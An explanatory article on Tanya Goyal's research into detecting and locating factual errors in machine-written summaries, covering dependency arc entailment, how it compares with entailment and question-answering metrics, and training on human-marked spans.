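# Tanya Goyal's work on fine-grained factuality evaluation of generated text

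## Factual errors in summaries and how they were checked before 2020

Tanya Goyal is an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University who works on natural language processing, particularly how to evaluate text that language models write. She completed her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2023 under Greg Durrett, held a postdoctoral post at Princeton, and joined Cornell in 2024. Much of her doctoral work is about identifying which part of a computer-generated summary or paraphrase is wrong.

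Summarization programs are broadly either extractive, copying sentences from the article they summarize (the source), or abstractive, composing new sentences word by word. By the late 2010s, abstractive programs wrote fluently but could still make factual errors. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a story about the British royal family. The source sentence was about Prince George, who would soon have a sibling, and the duchess, who was expecting the baby. The program paired George with the duchess's verb and wrote "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

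Summarization models make factual errors partly because of how they are trained. A model learns from articles paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and training adjusts it to make each word of the reference as probable as possible. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward a model for saying only what the source supports. Every word in a sentence can be probable even when the sentence pairs a verb with the wrong subject.

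Such errors were common. Falke and colleagues paid crowdworkers to check three leading systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The workers found errors in 8% of one system's summaries, 25% of another's and 26% of the third's. The system with the fewest errors also reworded the least. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found the same trade-off across more systems. The less a summary sentence overlapped with its source, the more likely it was to contain an error.

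### Support by the source and truth about the world

In this line of research, a factual error is content in a generated text that its source does not support. The term is slightly misleading, because unsupported content can be true. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary and one machine summary both placed the election in 2016, which was correct but counts as an error because the article does not mention the year. Conversely, a summary that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake contains no factual error. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) distinguish their task on this basis from fact-checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge. Checking a summary against its source requires only those two texts, but it cannot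 guarantee that either is true.

Researchers disagree about whether it is an error for a summary to add accurate information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues argue that background knowledge is acceptable if the resulting summary is accurate and better for it. When they asked annotators to check unsupported machine summaries against Wikipedia and Google, more than 90% of the added material was false. Counting every addition as an error therefore seldom gave different results from counting only false ones, at least for systems of that period. Goyal and Durrett (2021) still call factuality "ill-defined" in a footnote to *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, because each group of annotators decides for itself how much inference and world knowledge to allow.

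Maynez and colleagues divide unsupported content, which they call hallucination, by where it comes from. An intrinsic error misreads or wrongly combines information that is in the source. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, the source reported the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, and the summary gave that date as the day she died. An extrinsic error adds information that is not in the source. In the London story, one system renamed the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, "Nigel Goldsmith", although no Nigel appears in the article. Goyal and Durrett later subdivided both types by the grammatical role of the wrong words.

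### Two news datasets

Most research on these errors used two collections of news articles, which differ enough that results on one may not hold on the other.

CNN/DM combines articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that editors wrote for each story, usually three or four sentences in total. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles assembled to encourage rewording. A BBC article typically opens with a single sentence that sums up the story. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source.

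| | CNN | *Daily Mail* | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average summary length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words absent from the source | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the source | 54% | 54% | 83% |

XSum uses the opening sentence of each news article as the summary and removes it from the article. Journalists need not repeat facts from that sentence later, so the remaining text may not support them. First names are often lost this way. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) had to put the opening sentence back into each article because the missing facts made it hard for their annotators to identify errors in XSum summaries.

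Maynez and colleagues examined 500 XSum reference summaries and found that 76.9% contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported. (Goyal and Durrett cite the figure as 75%.) Extrinsic errors appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic errors in 7.4%. The journalists presumably had their facts right, but a model trained on such pairs learns to add details from outside the article and has no reliable way of getting them right. All four systems that Maynez and colleagues examined produced unsupported content in 73% to 79% of their XSum summaries. Durmus and colleagues tested one summarizer, BERTSUM, on both XSum and CNN/DM and had annotators judge its sentences, leaving out those copied straight from the source. On average, 95% of annotators accepted a CNN/DM sentence as faithful, compared with 61% for an XSum sentence.

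### Three kinds of automatic check

People can find these errors, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to judge each summary. Agreement was 0.51 for CNN/DM and 0.34 for XSum, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By 2020 researchers had three kinds of automatic check to use instead of human readers.

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It combines the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary into one number between 0 and 1. A summary can therefore score high while contradicting the reference. Wang and colleagues give the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" after "am". If the first is the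 reference and the second the summary, all seven reference words occur in the summary and seven of the summary's eight words occur in the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 0.93 and ROUGE-2 is 0.77. An accurate paraphrase in different words would score far lower.

ROUGE also compares the summary with a reference summary, although checking for factual errors requires comparing it with the source. On XSum, the reference is a poor substitute for the source. The machine summary that added "2016" to the London story scored higher for it because the journalist had added it too. Among the three systems that Falke and colleagues checked, the one with the fewest errors had the lowest ROUGE scores. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human judgments of whether the source supported a summary.

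**Sentence-level entailment.** One text entails another when the first supports the second. Researchers had already built large collections of sentence pairs, labelled by people as entailment, contradiction or neither, and had trained models to predict the labels. Applying such a model to summaries seems natural, since everything in a summary should follow from its source. Falke and colleagues scored a summary S with n sentences against a source D as follows:

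$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

Here N(d, s) is the model's estimated probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s. For each summary sentence, the formula takes the highest score from any source sentence, then averages these scores over the summary.

Entailment models were poor at detecting factual errors in summaries. Falke and colleagues gave five models 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The models scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32% to 43% of cases, compared with an error rate of 50% for guessing and 16% for people. One source sentence reported that the home built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary sentence said that "the home was built for inspection", and all five models put the probability of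 entailment at 96% or higher. Almost every word of that sentence occurs in the source, and entailment models tend to give higher scores to sentences that share words with the source. When Falke and colleagues used one of the models to choose among alternative summaries, the share with errors rose from 26% to 29%.

Kryściński and colleagues identified a further problem with comparing one summary sentence to one source sentence, which often leaves out information needed to judge whether the summary is correct. A summary sentence may draw on several parts of the article, and a pronoun in the source may refer to someone named a paragraph earlier. They tested an entailment model on 503 summary sentences, each paired with its full article, and reported its balanced accuracy. This measure, used throughout this research, is the average of a detector's accuracy on factual texts and its accuracy on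 non-factual ones. If 90 of 100 summaries are factual, a detector that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, the same as guessing. A detector that approves 72 of the 90 factual summaries and rejects 7 of the 10 non-factual ones is clearly more useful, although its ordinary accuracy is only 79%. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, the average of 80% and 70%. The entailment model's balanced accuracy was 51.5%.

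On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores had a correlation of 0.431 with human judgments of support, more than twice that of ROUGE. But a score that roughly tracks quality can still be a poor basis for a yes-or-no decision. Even a reliable entailment model would give only one label for a whole sentence, so the reader would still have to search for the mistake. Kryściński and colleagues trained their own detector on sentences they had corrupted using rules, and one version of it also highlights the span, or stretch of words, where a mistake is likely.

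**Question answering.** The newest approach in 2020 was to check a summary by comparing answers drawn from it with answers drawn from the source. Durmus and colleagues and Wang and colleagues independently developed versions of it. In Wang and colleagues' version, QAGS, a program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers. One model writes a question for each, and another answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. One summary of a rugby league match credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When asked who had scored their first try of the season, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the source, which exposed the error.

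On CNN/DM, the correlation between QAGS and human judgments was 0.55, against 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On XSum it fell to 0.17, still higher than for the other measures that Wang and colleagues tried. Maynez and colleagues built their own question-answering check for XSum and obtained a correlation of 0.044, the lowest of all their measures, so the results depend a good deal on the components used. Wang and colleagues examined 400 of their questions by hand and found that the main weakness was the model's answers from the article, which were wrong for 32.5% of the questions even though it could potentially have answered them. In another 8%, both answers were right but worded differently, and QAGS counted them as a mismatch.

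Because each question targets a particular phrase, this method appeared able to show where an error was, and Wang and colleagues presented that as an advantage. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, later tested the claim on two stronger successors of these metrics. Both located errors less well than a trivial rule that flags any content word absent from the source. This is partly because the questions repeat the summary's mistakes. In one example, the writer of the source collected matchbox labels, and the summary added an invented "for the past 15 years". The question became what the writer had been collecting for 15 years. The source doesn't answer that, so the metric marks "matchbox labels", the correct part, as wrong. Kamoi and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the unsupported words were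 outside names and noun phrases, the only parts these metrics check.

### The grammatical links in a sentence

All three approaches treat factuality as a yes-or-no matter. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) observed this of the metrics of the time in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. To show where a sentence goes wrong, a checker needs smaller units that cover verbs as well as nouns, which Goyal and Durrett took from grammar.

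A dependency parse describes a sentence as a set of labelled links, called dependency arcs, between pairs of words. Each arc connects a head word to a word that depends on it, and software can produce the parse automatically and with high accuracy. Goyal and Durrett use an example from a report on match-fixing in French football. According to the source, police had arrested a club's former president, and seven games involving the club, Nimes, were under investigation. The summary read "Seven games involving Nimes were arrested". Its arcs are:

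- "games" to "seven": the number of games
- "games" to "involving": a description of the games
- "involving" to "Nimes": the object of "involving"
- "arrested" to "were": the auxiliary verb that makes the passive
- "arrested" to "games": the subject of the passive verb, that is, what was arrested

There were seven games, and they involved Nimes, but the last dependency arc wrongly makes the games the thing arrested. A question-answering metric would probably generate the question of who or what was arrested, find "seven games" in the summary and the former president in the source, and mark the phrase "seven games" as the error, although the phrase itself is accurate. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) proposed instead checking whether the source supports each arc separately.

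## Judging each grammatical link in a sentence: dependency arc entailment

Goyal and Durrett named their method dependency arc entailment (DAE). They call an arc "entailed" if the source supports the relationship the arc expresses between its two words, and "non-entailed" otherwise. Unlike standard entailment datasets, DAE groups contradictions with statements that merely lack support, because a summary should contain neither. It therefore flags both intrinsic and extrinsic errors without distinguishing them.

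To handle reworded text, Goyal and Durrett also assume that the people and events in the summary match those in the source unless there is direct evidence that they don't. If the source describes a military takeover and the summary mentions a "military coup", they would check the arc from "coup" to "military" against the takeover.

DAE skips arcs that carry little meaning, such as those to articles, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. It also puts linking words such as "involving" in the arc's label, so one arc connects "games" to "Nimes" instead of two. This leaves three arcs to judge in "Seven games involving Nimes were arrested". Goyal and Durrett compare it with the source sentence "Seven games involving Nimes were investigated after Conrad was arrested last November". The source entails the arcs from "games" to "seven" and to "Nimes", but not the arc from "arrested" to "games".

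Every word of that summary occurs in the source, so a search for unfamiliar words would miss the mistake, which is in how the words connect. If the summary had ended with "arrested last November", the arc from "arrested" to "November" would count as entailed, since Conrad was arrested then. Because each arc is judged independently, only the false link is marked as an error.

### From word vectors to a sentence score

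DAE joins the source and the generated sentence into one text and feeds it to ELECTRA, a language model with 110 million parameters that Goyal and Durrett trained further for this task. ELECTRA turns each word into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it. Because ELECTRA processes the two texts together, the vector for "games" in the summary can reflect what happened to the games in the source.

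For each arc, DAE concatenates the vectors for the head word, the dependent word and the arc's grammatical label.

$$\mathbf{r}_a = [\mathbf{v}_{\text{head}};\ \mathbf{v}_{\text{dependent}};\ \mathbf{v}_{\text{label}}] \qquad p(y \mid a) = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{r}_a)$$

The matrix W, which the model learns in training, reduces these 2,304 numbers to two, one for each verdict. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The score of the whole sentence is the average probability of "entailed" over its set of arcs A:

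$$F = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} p(\text{entailed} \mid a)$$

Averaging the arc scores does not quite fit the definition, under which a single non-entailed arc makes a sentence non-factual. Using the lowest arc score would fit better, but Goyal and Durrett found this "very unstable", presumably because one misjudged arc then decides the result.

Averaging the arc scores can hide a false link, as some invented scores show. If the three Nimes arcs score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.06, the average is 0.66, which is low enough to raise suspicion. If the same false link appears in a sentence of 20 arcs and the other 19 score 0.95 each, the average is 0.91. An accurate sentence that rewords its source more freely might score 0.85 on all 20 arcs and so rank below the false one. The individual arc scores still show the error, since 0.06 stands out in both the short and the long sentence.

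### Training labels without annotators

Training this model requires many arcs labeled as entailed or not entailed. Goyal and Durrett produced these labels automatically from paraphrases rather than paying annotators, who would have had to understand grammatical labels and isolate the meaning of a single link. Entailment is also partly subjective, and some arcs have no clear answer once the context has changed too much.

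Their starting point was ParaNMT-50M, a collection of sentence pairs in which machine translation had produced one sentence as a paraphrase of the other. The procedure treats one sentence as the input and the other as the reference paraphrase:

1. Label every arc of the reference paraphrase as entailed.
2. Have a paraphrasing model write ten further versions of the input and rank them by how probable it finds them. The lowest-ranked versions are the most likely to contain errors.
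3. In the three lowest-ranked versions, label an arc as entailed if it also occurs in the input or the reference.
4. If an arc occurs in neither of those but does occur in the top-ranked version, leave it unlabelled. It may be a legitimate rewording, and training ignores it.
5. Label all remaining arcs in the lowest-ranked versions as non-entailed.
6. Add the top-ranked version to the data too, using only those of its arcs that occur in the input or the reference, all labelled as entailed.

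As an invented example, let the input be "The young minister visited the hospital on Monday" and the reference "On Monday the young minister went to the hospital". The top-ranked machine version is "The young minister toured the hospital on Monday", and a low-ranked one is "The hospital toured the young minister on Monday". The low-ranked version gets these labels:

| Arc in the low-ranked version | Where else it occurs | Label |
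|---|---|---|
| "minister" to "young" | Input and reference | Entailed |
| "toured" to "Monday" | Top-ranked version only | None |
| "toured" to "hospital", as its subject | Nowhere | Non-entailed |
| "toured" to "minister", as its object | Nowhere | Non-entailed |

From 20,000 sentence pairs, Goyal and Durrett obtained 100,000 training examples with 520,000 labelled arcs, about 70% of them entailed. They annotated 100 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 82% of the time. They considered this high quality, but with so many entailed arcs, much of the agreement would arise by chance. Some of the mismatched labels marked accurate synonyms as not entailed, and others marked an arc as entailed because the same arc occurred in the input, although its new context made it wrong.

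On held-out examples with automatic labels, the ELECTRA version of DAE classified 88.4% of arcs correctly. A rule that accepts an arc only if the input contains the same arc scored 74.2%. These figures measure how well each method reproduces the automatic labels, including their mistakes.

The choice of training data made a large difference. Goyal and Durrett also trained a model on sentences with randomly swapped words of the same part of speech, a common way to create errors. It scored 98.5% on more sentences of that kind but only 71.6% on the labels from machine paraphrases. Given accurate sentences with synonyms, it accepted 29.6% of the arcs. The model trained on machine paraphrases accepted 82.9%, and 96.0% after they added synonym examples to its training data. They used this version in all their later experiments. It was weaker on invented material, detecting 73.9% of the unsupported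 arcs in a test set built to measure this. Extra training examples raised this to 97.6%, but Goyal and Durrett left them out of the final model.

### Tests on summaries and paraphrases

The main test reused the 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences from Falke and colleagues. A method succeeds on a pair if it scores the correct sentence higher.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
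| QAGS (question answering) | 72.1% |
| Entailment model, BERT | 72.3% |
| Share of arcs also found in the source | 74.8% |
| Entailment model, RoBERTa | 78.3% |
| Entailment model, ELECTRA | 82.0% |
| DAE, ELECTRA | 83.6% |
| People | 83.9% |

DAE's lead over the best entailment model is 1.6 percentage points, or about six pairs out of 373. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The human figure is a modest target because Falke and colleagues measured it with crowdworkers, and careful experts might well do better.

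A footnote weakens the comparison further. Goyal and Durrett saved versions of each model during training, called checkpoints, and used the one that did best on the task the model was training for. A different checkpoint of the entailment model ranked summaries best, and it beat DAE's best checkpoint. The entailment model's ranking accuracy swung widely during training even as the model steadily improved at ordinary entailment, while DAE's ranking accuracy was more stable. Goyal and Durrett conclude that general entailment is a different problem from checking generated text. DAE was the safer choice for someone with no labelled summaries to select a checkpoint with, but it was not clearly more accurate.

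DAE did no better than the ELECTRA entailment model at telling correct paraphrases from incorrect ones. Goyal and Durrett generated ten paraphrases for each of 100 sentences, labelled them by hand and drew one correct and one incorrect paraphrase per sentence. Both models picked the correct one 79.0% of the time. DAE tended to accept any arc that also appeared in the input and reject any new one. This may have lowered its accuracy especially on this test, because the paraphrases came from the same program that had produced the errors in its training data.

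Experiments that gave both approaches similar training data provide better evidence for working with arcs. Using ParaNMT, Goyal and Durrett trained a sentence-level model to accept reference paraphrases and reject the three lowest-ranked machine versions. It chose correctly on 73.9% of the summary pairs, against 83.6% for DAE. They then trained a sentence-level model on 42,000 examples from MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, and DAE on 42,000 examples derived from MNLI sentences. The sentence-level model scored 68.8% and DAE scored 78.5%. Each gap was about 36 pairs, far more than the six in the main comparison. The gaps on paraphrases were wider, at 21 and 15 points.

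The ParaNMT comparison is somewhat unfair to the sentence-level model, because its training labels mark every low-ranked paraphrase as wrong, even if it is accurate. The model may also have learned to recognize machine-written text instead of errors. When trained on MNLI, the sentence-level model had human labels and still did worse than the arc model. However, its score of 68.8% is well below the 82.0% of the ELECTRA model in the main test, so arcs seem to help most when training data is scarce.

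### Errors that the arcs miss

DAE examines only the arcs in the generated sentence, so it cannot detect omissions. Goyal and Durrett give the example of a source that reads "In the morning, he goes jogging" and an output that reads only "In the morning". The output scores high because the source supports everything in it, even though the main point is missing.

Negation and quantity are also harder to capture. "The games were investigated" and "the games were not investigated" share the same arc between verb and subject, so DAE has to detect the "not" from the word vectors. Synonyms remained a weakness even after the extra training. In one paraphrase, the model gave a low score to an arc in which "changes" correctly replaced "variations", although it scored a plainly wrong replacement even lower.

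The training data has other limits. The reference paraphrases are machine translations, and some are wrong. Paraphrases also keep roughly the same level of detail as the original, whereas a summary may be more general. If a source calls John Howard the prime minister of Australia, it follows that he is a political representative of Australia, but paraphrase data contains few examples of this kind of inference. Goyal and Durrett accept this narrower notion of support because they consider it closer to what summarizers should write.

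Pagnoni and colleagues independently tested the 2020 model on FRANK, their collection of 2,250 machine summaries with human judgments. They measured how closely each metric's scores followed those judgments after controlling for differences between datasets and between summarization systems, since otherwise a metric could look good by scoring all XSum summaries lower. DAE's overall correlation was 0.16, above ROUGE-1 (0.14) and QAGS (0.06) but below FactCC (0.20), a detector that Kryściński and colleagues had trained on sentences corrupted by rules. BERTScore, a general measure of similarity between texts, reached 0.27 when it compared summaries with their sources.

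DAE's correlation was 0.25 on CNN/DM. On XSum it was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, although its rank correlation was 0.28. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that entailment metrics do badly on XSum because so many of its errors are additions from outside the article. That would fit DAE's weakness on invented material. But DAE had the highest correlation of any metric for errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

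Goyal and Durrett ran DAE on FRANK themselves and supplied the outputs. The test was hard for the model, which had learned from single sentences and could take in only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of source and summary combined. CNN/DM articles are often much longer, so the model never saw parts of them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the value of arcs themselves, but they do show that the 2020 model was not ready to check summaries of whole articles.

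### Does it find the right words?

The tests on the 373 pairs and FRANK used only scores for whole texts, so they did not test localization, the main reason for using arcs. The 2020 paper gave a handful of examples of localization in summaries but no measurements.

Kamoi and colleagues later measured it for a newer version of DAE and for two question-answering metrics, QuestEval and QAFactEval. The metrics had to identify which names and noun phrases contained an error, in summaries where people had marked the unsupported words. The summaries came from CLIFF, which covers both CNN/DM and XSum, and from a set of XSum summaries that Goyal and Durrett had annotated. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged phrases that are wrong with the share of wrong phrases that the metric flags. They cover only phrases that both question-answering metrics evaluated, which favours those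 metrics.

| Method | Goyal and Durrett's XSum set | CLIFF, CNN/DM | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag content words absent from the source | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The question-answering metrics came last on all three sets. They judged whole summaries reasonably well, and substantially better than DAE on Goyal and Durrett's set, but often for the wrong reason. A question that repeats an invented detail leads the metric to reject an accurate phrase, as with the matchbox labels, but the verdict on the whole summary is still correct because the summary does contain an error. In CLIFF's erroneous XSum summaries, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions repeated some invented content. For CNN/DM, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of accurate phrases when the question contained none of the summary's errors and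 65.4% when it repeated invented content.

Shorter questions repeat fewer errors but can be too vague. One summary correctly mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" could just as well be answered "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" from the source, and the metric would then count "Cambridgeshire" as a mistake.

To test whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, in short, intermediate and long forms, and gave them to QAFactEval's answering model. None of the three lengths located errors better than the automatic questions. Picking the best question for each phrase in hindsight did help, but that requires already knowing where the errors are. The writers could see QAFactEval's questions as they worked and often based their long questions on them, so the long questions were not a fully independent test.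 Kamoi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the problem lies in the question-answering approach itself and recommended entailment-based methods instead.

Both of DAE's creators co-wrote that study, which tested a version of DAE retrained on XSum summaries with human-marked errors rather than the 2020 model. This version clearly beat simple word matching only on CLIFF's XSum summaries. The two were nearly level on Goyal and Durrett's own set, which had only 46 test summaries. On CNN/DM, word matching located errors significantly better than DAE.

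## Training error detectors on summaries marked by people

The 2020 version of DAE learned from paraphrases that a program had written and labelled. In their 2021 paper, Goyal and Durrett found that this sort of synthetic data mostly does not contain the mistakes that summarizers make, and they retrained DAE on 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words.

### Which errors summarizers make

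Goyal and Durrett first sorted errors by hand. Their taxonomy has four classes: errors about entities, such as named people and places; errors about events (what happened, and who did it to whom); errors in other noun phrases; and garbled grammar and repetition. They split the first three into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The table applies the scheme to the match-fixing story, in which Jean-Marc Conrad, former president of the second-tier club Nimes, had tried to fix four matches. Some examples in the table come from Goyal and Durrett's conference talk, and others are invented.

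| Class | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Conrad Marc was arrested" | "Seven games involving Marseille" |
| Event | "Seven games were arrested" | "trying to fix matches by bribing players" |
| Noun phrase | "the second-tier president" | "its first match-fixing scandal" |
| Other | "Nimes has has landed in trouble" | (not split) |

The two authors annotated the summaries themselves. They agreed 74% of the time on what was an error and 84% on its type, so deciding whether the source supports a phrase was harder than classifying the error.

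They went through 100 XSum summaries and 50 CNN/DM summaries and found very different errors. On CNN/DM, 93% of the errors were intrinsic, compared with 33% on XSum, where 62% were extrinsic. One would expect extrinsic errors from models trained on XSum, because its reference summaries are full of outside details. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that the CNN/DM summaries came from older systems than the XSum summaries, so some of the difference may be due to the systems.

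### Why synthetic errors were poor training material

Goyal and Durrett tested two ways of producing errors automatically. The first takes a correct summary and swaps an entity, number or pronoun, turning "Seven games involving Nimes were investigated" into "Nine games involving Nimes were investigated". The second, their own method from 2020, uses the paraphrases that a model ranks lowest, such as "Last November, Nimes of games were investigated".

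They trained two sentence-level detectors, one on about 50,000 examples of each kind. Both scored above 90% on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but their balanced accuracy on real XSum summaries was between 51% and 54%, hardly better than guessing.

Synthetic errors are poor training data mainly because they differ from the errors that summarizers make. A swap changes a name or a number but leaves the verb alone, so training on swaps doesn't cover verb errors, such as a summary that says games were arrested. About two thirds of the swap errors in the inspected sample were intrinsic, meaning that they misstated information in the article, whereas XSum summarizers mostly add information that isn't there. Low-ranked paraphrases contain a wider range of mistakes, but many are clumsier than a modern summarizer's output. A detector can do well on either set by learning patterns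 specific to the program that made the errors. The 2020 paper had already found this problem with randomly swapped words, and the 2021 results showed that it also affected Goyal's own paraphrase data.

### From marked words to arc labels

Maynez and colleagues had already asked annotators to highlight unsupported spans in XSum summaries. The data's page on Hugging Face lists three judgments for each of 2,500 article-summary pairs (500 articles with five summaries each). Goyal and Durrett trained on 2,000 of these examples, while each synthetic set was 25 times as large.

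DAE needs labels on arcs, but the annotators had marked words. Goyal and Durrett therefore labelled an arc non-factual if either of its two words lay inside a marked span, and factual otherwise. One summary in the data begins "An 18th century coin believed to be worth more than £1m". If an annotator marks "18th century", the arc from "coin" to "century" becomes non-factual, while the arc from "believed" to "coin" remains factual. The conversion takes little work, and annotators do not have to understand grammatical labels. It is also somewhat imprecise, because marking a wrong verb makes every arc attached to it non-factual, including one to a correct date.

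The 2021 version labels a whole summary non-factual if it contains even one non-factual arc. The 2020 version took an average across arcs, so a single false arc could go unnoticed in a long sentence. However, the 2021 rule produces more false alarms on longer summaries. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of factual arcs, independently of one another, it would flag a correct summary with 20 arcs about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰) and one with 40 arcs about 55% of the time. In practice the mistakes are probably not independent, because neighbouring arcs share words, and clustered mistakes would affect fewer summaries.

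### Learning from a single verdict

To test whether the gain from human data came from the marked words or just from training on real errors, Goyal and Durrett trained another version, DAE-Weak. It has the same arc-based design but learns only whether each summary as a whole is factual.

The model has to work out for itself which arcs are to blame. Let p(a) be the probability it gives to arc a being factual. If it treats the arcs as independent, the probability that the whole summary is factual is the product over its set of arcs A:

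$$P = \prod_{a \in A} p(a)$$

A summary is non-factual if at least one arc is, which has probability 1 − P. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct verdict:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log P & \text{if the summary is factual} \\ -\log(1 - P) & \text{if it is non-factual} \end{cases}$$

Take a summary with two arcs, which the model considers factual with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The probability that both are factual is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the probability of at least one error is 0.73. If the annotators called the summary factual, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training raises both probabilities. If they called it non-factual, the loss is only 0.31, and training lowers both probabilities, though not equally. The pressure on an arc's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it is factual) is

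$$\frac{P}{1-P}\,\bigl(1 - p(a)\bigr)$$

This comes to 0.04 for the first arc and 0.26 for the second, about seven times as much. Training therefore attributes the error mainly to the arc that the model already rated as more likely to be wrong. This works if the model's early ratings are roughly right. If they are wrong, a single label for the whole summary does little to correct them, whereas a marked span would.

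The results, in balanced accuracy, were as follows. The first three rows are sentence-level models.

| Training data and model | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swaps | 50.9% | 72.3% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| Human verdicts | 65.6% | |
| Human verdicts, DAE-Weak | 70.9% | |
| Human-marked spans, DAE | 78.7% | 55.9% |

The sentence-level model scored 11 points higher when trained on real errors than on the better synthetic set, even though there were so few real errors. Switching to arcs without extra information added 5.3 points, and training on the locations of the errors added another 7.8. The last three models were trained on the same summaries, so this comparison is stronger evidence for fine-grained training than anything in the 2020 paper.

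The advantage disappeared on CNN/DM, where the DAE model trained on XSum scored 55.9%, well below a sentence-level model trained on entity swaps. Most CNN/DM errors rearrange facts from the article, as swaps do, and a model that has learned to detect invented details will miss many of them. Two thousand marked summaries were enough to train a good detector for XSum, but not a general one.

Higher accuracy on whole summaries also does not guarantee that a model will locate errors well. Kamoi and colleagues found that this retrained model's ability to locate errors varied widely between datasets.

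### Teaching a summarizer to skip unsupported words

A detector that works on single words can also help clean training data. Most XSum references contain unsupported words, so discarding every affected pair would leave little to train on. In an example from Goyal and Durrett, the reference describes a "medieval coin". The description is true, but the article does not support it. The rest of the sentence may still be good training material.

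Goyal and Durrett ran DAE over the reference summaries and removed the flagged words from the training objective, a technique known as masking. For a source x and a reference summary with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the summarizer minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where m is 0 for a word that DAE considers unsupported and 1 for any other. Ordinary training sets m to 1 everywhere and so rewards the summarizer for guessing "medieval". With masking, it gets no reward for the guess, although nothing penalizes it for making one either.

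Seven raters judged the output for each of 50 articles. Average factuality rose from 37.4 to 46.5 out of 100, a worthwhile gain, though most of the problem remained. The human ratings matter because the paper's automatic error rates came from DAE itself. A summarizer trained to avoid what DAE flags should score well on DAE whether or not people find its summaries more factual. Goyal and Durrett also chose the checkpoint using test data, which tends to inflate results.

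A summarizer can become more factual just by copying more of its source. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested masked training for this effect on two other datasets, Gigaword (news headlines) and Wikihow (how-to articles). They divided the training examples into four groups by how much each reference summary copied from its source, and trained an ordinary model on each group. These controls showed how faithful a summarizer becomes through copying alone. Three annotators then rated each system's summaries of 200 articles.

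On Gigaword, masking raised the share of "faithful" ratings from 83.3% to 86.3%, but the share of summary words taken from the source also rose, from 76.1% to 78.2%. Linear interpolation between the two nearest control models gives an ordinary summarizer with that much copying a score of about 87.5%, slightly better than the masked one. On Wikihow, masking raised faithfulness from 86.9% to 88.8% and beat the controls. Ladhak and colleagues concluded that masking's benefits were inconsistent. But they had deliberately avoided XSum because its references are so unreliable, which is the problem masking was meant to solve. Their results therefore cast less doubt on masking for XSum than on masking as a general remedy.

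Goyal soon found a simpler alternative to a detector. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that, during training, summarizers learn to copy early and learn unsupported details late. Even at the end of training, a model gives the unsupported words in a reference summary lower probability than the supported ones, so these probabilities can be used instead of a detector's labels. The team trained a model on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 ignored roughly the half of the words to which the model gave the lowest probability.

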